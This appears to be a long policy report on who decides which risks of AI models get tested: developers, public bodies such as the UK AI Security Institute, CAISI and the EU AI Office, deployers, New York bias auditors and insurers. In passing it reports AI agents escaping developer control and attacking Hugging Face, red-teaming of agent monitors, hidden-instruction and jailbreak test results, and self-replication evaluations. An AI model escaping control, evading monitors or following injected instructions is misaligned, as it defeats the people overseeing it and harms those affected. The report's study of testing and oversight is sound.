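Protecting vetted researchers from lawsuits would widen their choice of subjects most for risks that show up in ordinary use, such as bias or manipulation. It would do little for questions about training, because it wouldn't give researchers the records. It also wouldn't let them test a model before its public release. Developers might worry that criminals would pose as researchers, so the value of the protection depends heavily on the vetting. If the developer did the vetting itself, it would regain some of the control that uninvited research is supposed to avoid.

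### Security, secrets and disruption

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help attackers, and every outsider who holds such information is another target. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) says its precautions include limiting most logins to approved devices and letting researchers see records only from models they have permission to study. Such precautions, or having evaluators work on the developer's computers at its offices, address much of the security concern, but a person could still repeat what they have read.

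Trade secrets are harder to handle because the same fact can be valuable to a rival and relevant to safety. Suppose a developer changes a model's design so that it does more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. The change might be very valuable to a competitor, but an evaluator that doesn't know about it could trust the readable reasoning too much. Sharing such facts with a separate team inside the evaluator, like the one METR has at Anthropic, seems better than withholding them, provided the team stays separate.

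Outside evaluations also disrupt the company's work, because its researchers spend time explaining their systems to evaluators. A report that reveals an unfixed flaw may help someone exploit it, which justifies some delay before publication. That risk is a weaker reason to delay conclusions about how managers responded to a warning, because publishing them doesn't give an attacker anything to use.

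Critics reply that even generous access may achieve little if the team is small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. He expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's company sells security services and he has no inside knowledge of METR's work, but the problem he describes has already occurred. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days in total at OpenAI, Mother Jones reports. They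 had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers.

Small teams can still find serious faults when the question is narrow. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had done the same at OpenAI in three weeks.

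Evaluators who read only some of a company's records can find important problems and still miss others. Suppose a company has five hidden problems, each visible in only one internal record, and the evaluators have time to read a random 30% of the records. They have an 83% chance of finding at least one problem, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of finding all five. If the company chooses which 30% they read, nobody outside the company can calculate either chance.

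## What do public programmes choose to test?

A government can decide to test for a danger that no developer wants to study, but it may be unable to run the test if officials have no more right to see an unreleased model than any other outsider. The three main public programmes (the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and the EU AI Office) choose to test for many of the same risks. They differ more in their budgets, in who picks the risks and in whether a developer can refuse them access.

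### Mandates, money and access

The AI Security Institute is a British government research organisation. It tests models before and after release, advises ministers and gives grants to outside researchers. It isn't a regulator, so developers show it unreleased models by agreement. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. Mint's *AI oversight* calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing the most advanced models, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises it another £120 million. It used to belong to the science department, but the government's website now places it in the Cabinet Office.

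CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, and CAISI has since changed its name. Its job, according to NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, as the Associated Press reports in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

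The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the other two lack. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's documents don't show whether the model complies, or when it wants to investigate a large-scale risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but they include lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as people who can test a model.

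| | AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year, with £120 million more promised | $10 million a year | €9.08 million tender for outside technical help |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A small team without a permanent director | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work |
| Access before release | By agreement | By agreement with five developers | Can demand access by law |
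| Main risks | Hacking, weak safeguards, misaligned or autonomous AI, influence on people | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models | Hacking, CBRN weapons, loss of control, manipulation |
| Who sets the list | Ministers set the remit and researchers choose within it | Commerce Department and White House | The AI Act, its Code of Practice and the office's contracts |

The first two of CAISI's five agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the other three, which cover tests of unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

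CAISI also works with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, which may run classified tests of their own. The American government may therefore test for more risks than its published work shows, but outsiders can't check.

### What the renamings changed

In February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) describes the new focus as serious risks with security implications, along with crime prevention. The government said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech or bias, which was already missing from most developers' release reports. The change may have made less difference to the testing itself, because the institute's first published results, in 2024, had mostly concerned chemistry, biology, hacking, autonomous agents and safeguards.

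The institute's current list is also broader than its name suggests. It includes how AI might influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, how society can cope with widespread use of AI, and alignment and control (how people can oversee a system that doesn't behave as intended). In November 2026 the institute's directors briefed the prime minister on the danger of AI systems that build their own successors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

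The Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute, now called CAISI, in June 2025. The institute had worked on standards for making AI models transparent, robust and reliable, whereas the renamed centre was to strengthen American competitiveness and guard against foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". Attention to foreign models increased the most, and CAISI now examines them for hidden backdoors and malicious behaviour.

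CAISI is mandated to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That wording favours harms officials can already point to, and a programme that waits for an incident to demonstrate a risk will start testing for it late. In 2025, officials could easily have left out the danger of AI agents escaping their developer's control, which became demonstrable when agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

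The White House has promoted testing for hacking more than testing for any other risk. An executive order of June 2026 directs the government to test leading models for hacking skills before release, and developers are to give agencies up to 30 days of early access, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. People outside government cannot tell which risks the framework leaves out while it remains secret.

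### How the EU bought its tests

In 2025 the EU AI Office specified the risks it wanted tested when it invited outside organisations to bid for €9.08 million of work in six lots. Four lots matched the large-scale risks named in the Code of Practice. A fifth covered "sociotechnical" risks, a broad term for harms that arise from how people and institutions use AI. The sixth was for software to test AI agents.

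In a tender like this, the buyer names the risk before it knows who will do the testing. A firm that wins the manipulation contract has to study manipulation, even if it specialises in hacking. The office also sets aside money for each risk it names, so manipulation doesn't have to compete with biological weapons for funding every time someone plans a test. But bidders will probably offer methods they already have, and a risk without its own lot gets no funding until the next tender.

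Donors pay for some of the testing on subjects the EU has chosen. Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000 for its manipulation tests because it believed the EU AI Office lacked the capacity to enforce its own standards on manipulation. The charity has a reason to describe its grants as urgently needed, but it had to find a gap that neither developers nor the public budget had filled. It says Google is the only major developer that tracks manipulation as a formal capability in its published safety framework.

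In an earlier FAR.AI test, Google's Gemini refused direct requests to endorse mass violence but would try to persuade a user to endorse it. After FAR.AI reported the problem, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on these topics by more than 50 percentage points.

### What the public bodies found

In September 2025, NIST's CAISI published an evaluation comparing several leading models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with American models on skill, security and political content. One test hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for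 the American models.

CAISI also counted how often the models repeated what it classed as false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The DeepSeek models did so about four times as often as the American models. CAISI chose this subject for political reasons and also chose which American models to compare, but neither choice makes the security results wrong. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the tests, so these results are easier to check than most government findings about American models.

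In October 2026, Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, published DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with CAISI. The test has 600 questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to make a particular protein. About 30 leading models typically answered half of the questions correctly, and the best got about 67% right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

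Scale wanted to learn how much a model could help a novice produce something harmful, but accuracy on questions is only indirect evidence of that. The finding about refusals is more useful, because it concerns the model's own behaviour and suggests that its safeguards are poorly matched to the risks. Scale has kept the questions secret so developers can't train models on them.

Britain's AI Security Institute has published comparisons across companies. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. It also tested some of the steps a model would need to copy itself to another computer. Success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though in simplified settings easier than the real world. The six public benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined had no questions on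 this danger.

The institute's researchers also worked with universities to study persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring the argument to the individual had a much smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

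A developer could have run this experiment, but it would have had less reason to publish the result. The study includes rivals' models, and its finding about accuracy reflects badly on the whole industry. It also needed tens of thousands of participants, which is expensive for research that doesn't lead to a product.

### Did public choice add coverage?

Public programmes added tests of manipulation and persuasion. Both the EU's and the British lists include them, but most developers don't formally treat them as dangers. CAISI added tests of foreign models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. American developers have little reason to publish a thorough security test of a Chinese competitor, and the competitor may not want to publish one itself.

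Hacking and weapons are a different case because developers already test for both, so public bodies mostly added a second check. That can still be valuable, because a tester who doesn't work for the developer has no stake in the safeguard holding. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, a reporter watched four of the AI Security Institute's experts ask a chatbot for help making anthrax, then use a custom algorithm when it refused. This work makes the testing of a known risk more reliable, but it doesn't cover risks that weren't already being tested.

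Public programmes did little to test the social effects that developers neglect. Neither the British list nor CAISI's names bias, privacy, environmental cost or the working conditions of people who label data, though the EU's sociotechnical lot may cover some of these subjects. Governments and developers seem to have converged on dangers that are sudden, severe and easy to describe as security matters, and both give little attention to harms that build up slowly.

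A public list doesn't guarantee that officials make every decision, either. In February 2025 Scale became the first outside evaluator that CAISI's predecessor authorised to test models on its behalf. The two were to develop the criteria jointly, for subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Developers could test each model once and then choose whether to share the results with government institutes. This would have limited their ability to retest a model until it scored well, but they could still withhold a bad result. DualChem, the first benchmark from this partnership, appeared 20 months later.

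### Designing a test and being able to run it

A public body may choose which risk to test for but still depend on someone else to run the test. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Sumaya Nur Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, which is control over what an evaluation tests and how, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs. An evaluator may have only part of the design authority, for example if it writes the questions while someone else decides what counts as harm and how to score the answers.

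| | Evaluator designs the test | Others design the test |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator controls at least some of the resources | Constrained independence: 3 of the 12 African projects | Execution without design: none of the 12 |
| Others control the resources, or the evaluator has none | Dependent innovation: 5 of the 12 | Extractive collaboration: 4 of the 12 |

AfroBench tested models in 64 African languages. African researchers designed it but relied on two providers for computing credits, which could expire. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a charity's grant to pay for about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips and controlled its work from design to publication. In a third project, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a study that researchers in Barcelona designed and analysed. The study needed only one consumer graphics card, so a shortage of expensive hardware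 can't explain why the hospitals didn't run it themselves.

Adan and colleagues rate only two of the twelve projects as highly independent, and both controlled their design and their resources. Projects that controlled only their design were at most partially independent. This result is partly due to the definitions, because the researchers count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also treat a charity's grant as a resource the evaluator controls until the money runs out. If they had counted donors as an outside influence, Sunbird would have looked less independent.

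The researchers examined three joint testing exercises to see whether the pattern was limited to Africa. The international network of government AI institutes, whose ten members include the three public programmes, ran the exercises. The first was a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, tested models in several languages and on hacking. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents.

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew from annotating and analysing answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise to writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation in the third. This put risks that mattered to Kenya into an international test, but the lead institute ran the tasks, using a scoring system that Kenya had not set.

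Low national income doesn't fully explain this division of labour. Canada is a rich country but, like Kenya, has no documented role in running models in any of the exercises. Australia ran its own tests in the two later ones. In the third exercise, the EU AI Office ran tests that other institutes had designed. Canada may have preferred to concentrate on languages, and the published reports may leave out some of what the smaller participants did.

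The exercise on agents also shows how scoring can go wrong when the people who know a language don't control the tools. The AI models that graded the answers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belonged to the network, and Kenya had little control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this division of roles caused the errors, but it gave the least power to correct them to the people best able to notice them.

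The three large programmes can each choose a risk to test on their own, but they need others' help to find out how serious it is. The AI Security Institute has money, computers and staff who can design tests, but it needs developers' permission to see unreleased models. CAISI also needs permission and has far less money. The EU AI Office can legally demand access but buys much of its expertise from contractors.

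### Should officials choose their own targets?

A public body with a fixed budget must decide what to test. Officials with discretion can use what they know, but they may also favour uncontroversial subjects or spare well-connected companies. Strict rules or random selection would prevent this but would waste some tests on unlikely problems.

The best evidence on this trade-off comes from pollution inspections in Gujarat, the Indian state where the same researchers ran their experiment on auditors' pay. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random but still chose where to make its usual ones.

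Doubling inspections raised compliance only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters, the main targets of punishment, than the inspections the regulator chose. The researchers used the results to model how the regulator picked plants to inspect. They estimated that half of the plants got less than one discretionary inspection a year, while the plants the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. An inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as a random one.

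Officials therefore used their discretion well, even though their information about pollution was poor. This is a good reason not to replace expert judgement in AI testing with a lottery. If the AI Security Institute suspects that a model has weak safeguards, it should probably spend more time on that model than on one chosen at random.

The study is much less informative about which kinds of danger officials should choose to test for. Gujarat's regulator chose which plants to inspect, but the law had already set the pollutants and their limits. A British minister who replaces bias with crime as a subject for testing is doing something more like changing the list of pollutants. The regulator could also punish the plants it caught, whereas a British or American test may have no effect unless the developer acts on it.

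Officials who test only where they expect trouble won't learn whether they are wrong about the rest, so choosing a small share of tests at random could be a useful check. Suppose an institute has a list of 40 risks and can test ten a year. If officials always choose the same eight and draw the other two at random, each of the remaining 32 risks has a 1 in 16 chance of being tested each year, or about 28% over five years. If they choose six and draw four, the five-year chance for each of the other 34 rises to about 47%, but this leaves two fewer tests a year for the dangers that worry them most.

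### Political direction

Politicians influence which subjects public programmes test, though nobody has measured how often political pressure changes the result of an AI evaluation. A single announcement took bias off the British institute's list of priorities. CAISI's mandate goes further and also requires the centre to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensure American dominance of international standards. Those goals give the centre a reason to publicise weaknesses in Chinese models and to be more discreet about weaknesses in American ones.

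CAISI has also moved closer to the president. In October 2026, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. By then CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking for an explanation since August.

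Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money, ABC News reports. Both could happen. A better-funded centre that reported its findings only to the White House might make the government's own decisions safer, but researchers, customers and foreign governments would learn nothing from its tests.

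Political attention has helped the British institute. In mid-2026 Founders Pledge warned that support for it had weakened and funded a campaign to defend it. By the end of the year the institute had been promised £120 million more, and the prime minister was citing its letter to Parliament. A longer-term budget would protect it from shifts in political support, but ministers could still change its remit.

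### Goodwill, industry staff and capacity

A voluntary programme cannot compel a developer to share a model it withholds, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the British institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. The institute might lose access to the next model if it openly supported new laws or published a harsh report.

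A government has more ways to respond than a nonprofit evaluator. The American government has already restricted access to Fable and GPT-5.6, so its "voluntary" requests may be hard to refuse. Britain has less leverage over American companies. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister asks developers to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but doesn't require them to accept it.

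Britain also accepts help from the companies its institute tests. A separate AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and won't judge the companies' models. Even so, a government that depends on companies' credits for one programme may be more reluctant to anger those companies when it tests their models in another.

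Many of the people who test models for governments used to build them. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Other senior staff have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They may share their former colleagues' view of which dangers matter, or hope to return to the industry. The institute would struggle to hire people who can find flaws in advanced models but have no such ties. Its letter to the prime minister warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", which is weak evidence that its staff haven't become lenient towards developers.

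Limited capacity probably restricts public programmes' choice of risks more than industry ties do. Building the $2 million hacking test based on unpublished flaws would take a fifth of CAISI's yearly budget, not counting the cost of running it. CAISI can cover more subjects by sharing the work with companies such as Scale, and the EU AI Office can do so by hiring contractors. But each needs enough experts of its own to tell whether the contractor tested the danger it was paid to test.

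## What do customers and insurers want tested?

Most deployers, the organisations that build an AI model into their own service, want to know how accurate the system is on their own task, whether it could leak data, what their legal exposure is, and whether someone could trick it into misbehaving. For example, a hospital that uses a model to summarise medical reports needs to know how often a summary leaves out a diagnosis, whether the system could show one patient's records to another, and who pays if a doctor relies on a bad summary. The hospital learns little about these from the model's score on hacking challenges.

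Contracts with developers add to a deployer's legal exposure. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). If a retailer paid $100,000 a year for a model that mistakenly granted $3 million of refunds, the retailer would have to absorb at least $2.9 million, even if OpenAI were at fault. Several large developers protect customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims of discrimination, defamation or physical injury. A deployer therefore has more reason to test for those harms than for copyright infringement. It has little reason to test whether the underlying model could help a stranger make a weapon, because it probably wouldn't owe anything if that happened.

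### Singapore's pairing of deployers and testers

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. By May they had paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) lists pilot applications including an airport's virtual assistant, an assistant for money-laundering investigations, a bank's internal chatbot, a health adviser and a tool for summarising medical reports.

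The organisers required each application to be in use or intended for use, and the tester to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed it. Testers examined the whole application, not just the model inside it, because an application can fail even when its model works well. For example, an airport assistant with an excellent model might still send passengers to the wrong gate because it uses an old timetable.

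The Starter Kit, a guide that IMDA was drafting at the time, covered four risks: false information, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to hostile prompts. The pilot's permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists three more risks from a later version of the kit: effects on health and safety, lack of human oversight, and breaches of regulations. Tests last up to three months and end in a published case study or report, but they don't give the application regulatory approval.

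Both programmes deliberately left out the underlying models, and the seven risks don't include weapons, AI that escapes human control or the treatment of data workers. The main overlap with government testing is hostile prompts. A bank wants to know whether an attacker could hide instructions in an email and make its AI agent leak account details, and the same weakness could cause much more damage in an agent with wider powers.

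Neither the OECD's entry nor the introduction to the AI Verify Foundation's main report gives the payment terms. Testing firms had a reason to take part even for a low fee, since the sandbox lets them try out their methods and meet potential customers. That also gives them a reason to please the deployer. Participation is voluntary, so a deployer that suspected its application was unsafe could stay away.

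### Bias audits in New York

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group selected at the highest rate. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

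New York City chose which risk to test and how to measure it, but the employer chooses the auditor. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists no minimum ratio among the main duties. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still meet all of these duties, though a rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination case. The audit also doesn't have to show whether the tool picks good workers or disadvantages older or disabled people.

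Early compliance looked very low. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked what 391 employers had published. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says they were undergraduates on a Cornell University course who searched the employers' websites for audits and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count that found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

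These counts can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may use one but have decided the law doesn't cover it, or may be ignoring the law.

Employers have a lot of room to decide that they aren't covered. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human judgement. Suppose one employer weights the tool's score at 45% and an interview at 55%. A second weights the tool at 34%, and an interview and a written test at 33% each. Unless the tool overrules other conclusions, the law covers the second employer but not the first, even though the first relies on the tool more. The first could also have lowered the tool's weight from 55% to avoid the audit, and nobody outside the company would normally see the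 weights.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. It also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to make most of the recommended changes.

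Better enforcement would help with bad audits, but a complaint system can't do much about missing ones, because an applicant who doesn't know that a tool rejected her won't know to complain. The city could instead require every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool and to explain any exemption it claims. An employer that published nothing would then clearly be breaking the rule, and officials could check a sample of the explanations.

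Deployers can also commission tests that the public never sees. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps the lawyers' advice out of court. An employer could use the review to fix a biased tool, but applicants wouldn't learn about the bias.

### Shared tests and government contracts

Few deployers can afford an in-depth test of their own. Commercial evaluators can spread the cost by selling or publishing results that many buyers can use. Vals AI, for example, scores models on professional work in fields such as law and finance. If a legal test costs $300,000 to build, 50 law firms could split the cost at $6,000 each. The test wouldn't measure how a model performs on any one firm's files, so a firm might use the shared results to choose three candidates and then test those on its own files.

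If the evaluator publishes its results for free, law firms can use them without paying, so it has to earn its money elsewhere. If that money comes from developers that want a good ranking, the law firms are relying on a tester paid by the seller.

A government department can ask for more than a law firm can because it buys on a larger scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments make audits a condition of buying AI, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defence. It also proposes four levels of assurance that a contract could refer to. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. The paper recommends that the leading developers reach this level soon. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

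Governments can set these terms without a new law, since a developer that dislikes them can turn down the contract. That also limits what governments can demand. If a contract is worth $50 million to a developer and the required audit would delay a release at a cost of $80 million, the developer will refuse the contract. Unlike a private customer, though, a government can use a contract to protect people who don't use the product. A ministry buying software to sort its mail could require the developer to test whether the underlying model would help with biological weapons.

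### Insurance on sale in 2026

Many business policies neither include nor exclude losses caused by AI, which is known as silent cover. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in policies written without agents in mind, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC sells insurance designed for AI agents, so it has an interest in the finding.

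Insurers are now trying to limit this exposure. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers have filed to exclude some AI losses, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Insurers don't always use the exclusions they get approved. AIG, for instance, has said it has no current plans to use its own. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey consider the worries about AI's insurability exaggerated or unwarranted, and point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims.

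A few insurers sell cover made for AI. The last column of the table is an inference from what each policy covers.

| Seller | What the policy covers | What the insurer most needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system's performance falling below an agreed level | Accuracy on the customer's own task |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations, up to $25 million | Error rates and legal compliance |
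| AIUC | Losses from AI agents, up to $50 million | Whether an agent stays safe and reliable as it changes |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Which uses are likely to lead to lawsuits |
| AXA XL | Poisoned data, infringement and breaches of the EU's AI Act, for companies with their own models | Where the training data came from and who controls it |

AIUC ties cover to testing most closely. To get a policy, a company must have its AI agent certified against the AIUC-1 standard, which involves outside evaluations every quarter. These insurers mostly want to know the same things as deployers, because they pay when a deployer's product fails. None of the policies in the table is designed to compensate the victims of a pandemic or a large cyberattack.

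AI developers can buy little insurance compared with the claims against them. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds to settle a single copyright case.

### How an insurer's own money changes the test

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes that the government require developers to carry liability insurance, instead of relying on verification organisations that developers would choose and pay. The insurer would assess the developer's risks, either with its own specialists or by hiring an independent evaluator.

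Suppose a policy pays $50 million if a developer's model causes a serious accident, and the true chance of one is 4% a year. The insurer would pay an average of $2 million a year. If a lenient tester puts the chance at 1% and the insurer prices the policy accordingly, the insurer will collect about $500,000 a year to cover claims and lose an average of $1.5 million. A tester working for a fee would keep it whatever happened. If the test is too harsh, the insurer can lose the developer's business to a rival that has a better estimate and offers a lower price.

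An insurer may have to pay claims after it sells a policy, so it has a reason to keep watching the developer and to demand repairs before it renews. Weil expects annual policies that cover the whole company, with a new assessment whenever the developer plans a large training run or decides to let anyone download a model. He proposes that insurers charge more for systems that are hard to evaluate, which would give developers a financial reason to provide access. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but it wouldn't have to judge the models itself.

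Weil gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with the support of fire insurers. The insurers wanted honest tests because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the testing, but he thinks the arrangement still works because faulty electrical products usually hurt the people who buy them. AI can harm people who never bought it, so customers put less pressure on developers to test for that harm.

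The argument holds only if whoever judges the test result also pays the claims. Armilla sells policies backed by other companies at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. If a seller earns a commission on each policy while someone else bears the losses, the seller has a reason to accept a lenient test. The backers can guard against this by checking the seller's decisions or making it share the losses.

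### Missing data and insurers' mixed record

Insurers have little data for pricing AI policies. Known losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada lost because of its chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Insurers also often don't know which models their customers use, or for what. Testing can't supply the missing information if insurers lack access to the models. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and outdated public benchmarks had left insurers unable to evaluate the leading models.

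Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, thinks people make too much of the lack of data on past AI losses. Every new technology starts without such data, and attacking a live AI system to see how it fails is far cheaper for an insurer than testing a nuclear reactor to destruction. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while the latest government report estimated one per 20,000. Trout works for AIUC, though he finished the research before he joined.

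The nuclear example shows that insurers can improve on an official estimate with little data, but AI risk is harder to estimate than nuclear risk. The United States has around a hundred commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, whereas thousands of companies may use the same AI model in different ways. An attack on a test system can show that a failure is possible, but the insurer still has to guess how often real users will cause one.

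Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. The academics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on making customers secure. Insurers also enforced security requirements inconsistently and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have encouraged more attacks. Trout adds that some insurers supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, so that nobody could use them as evidence of negligence. An insurer pays for legal liability, so it may prefer a good legal defence to a test that reveals a fault.

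He expects insurers to do better if they monitor customers continuously, as some cyber insurers now do, and if the law makes it harder to avoid liability by hiding evidence. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standard reports of AI incidents, and CSIS proposes a national database for them. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers, sponsored the CSIS research, but Schwarcz and Wolff want much the same data even though they are sceptical of insurers as regulators.

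### Losses too large for any policy

An insurer has no financial interest in losses above its policy's limit, much as a developer has none in losses beyond what it could pay. It would therefore pay to test how likely a claim is to reach the limit, but not how far losses could exceed it.

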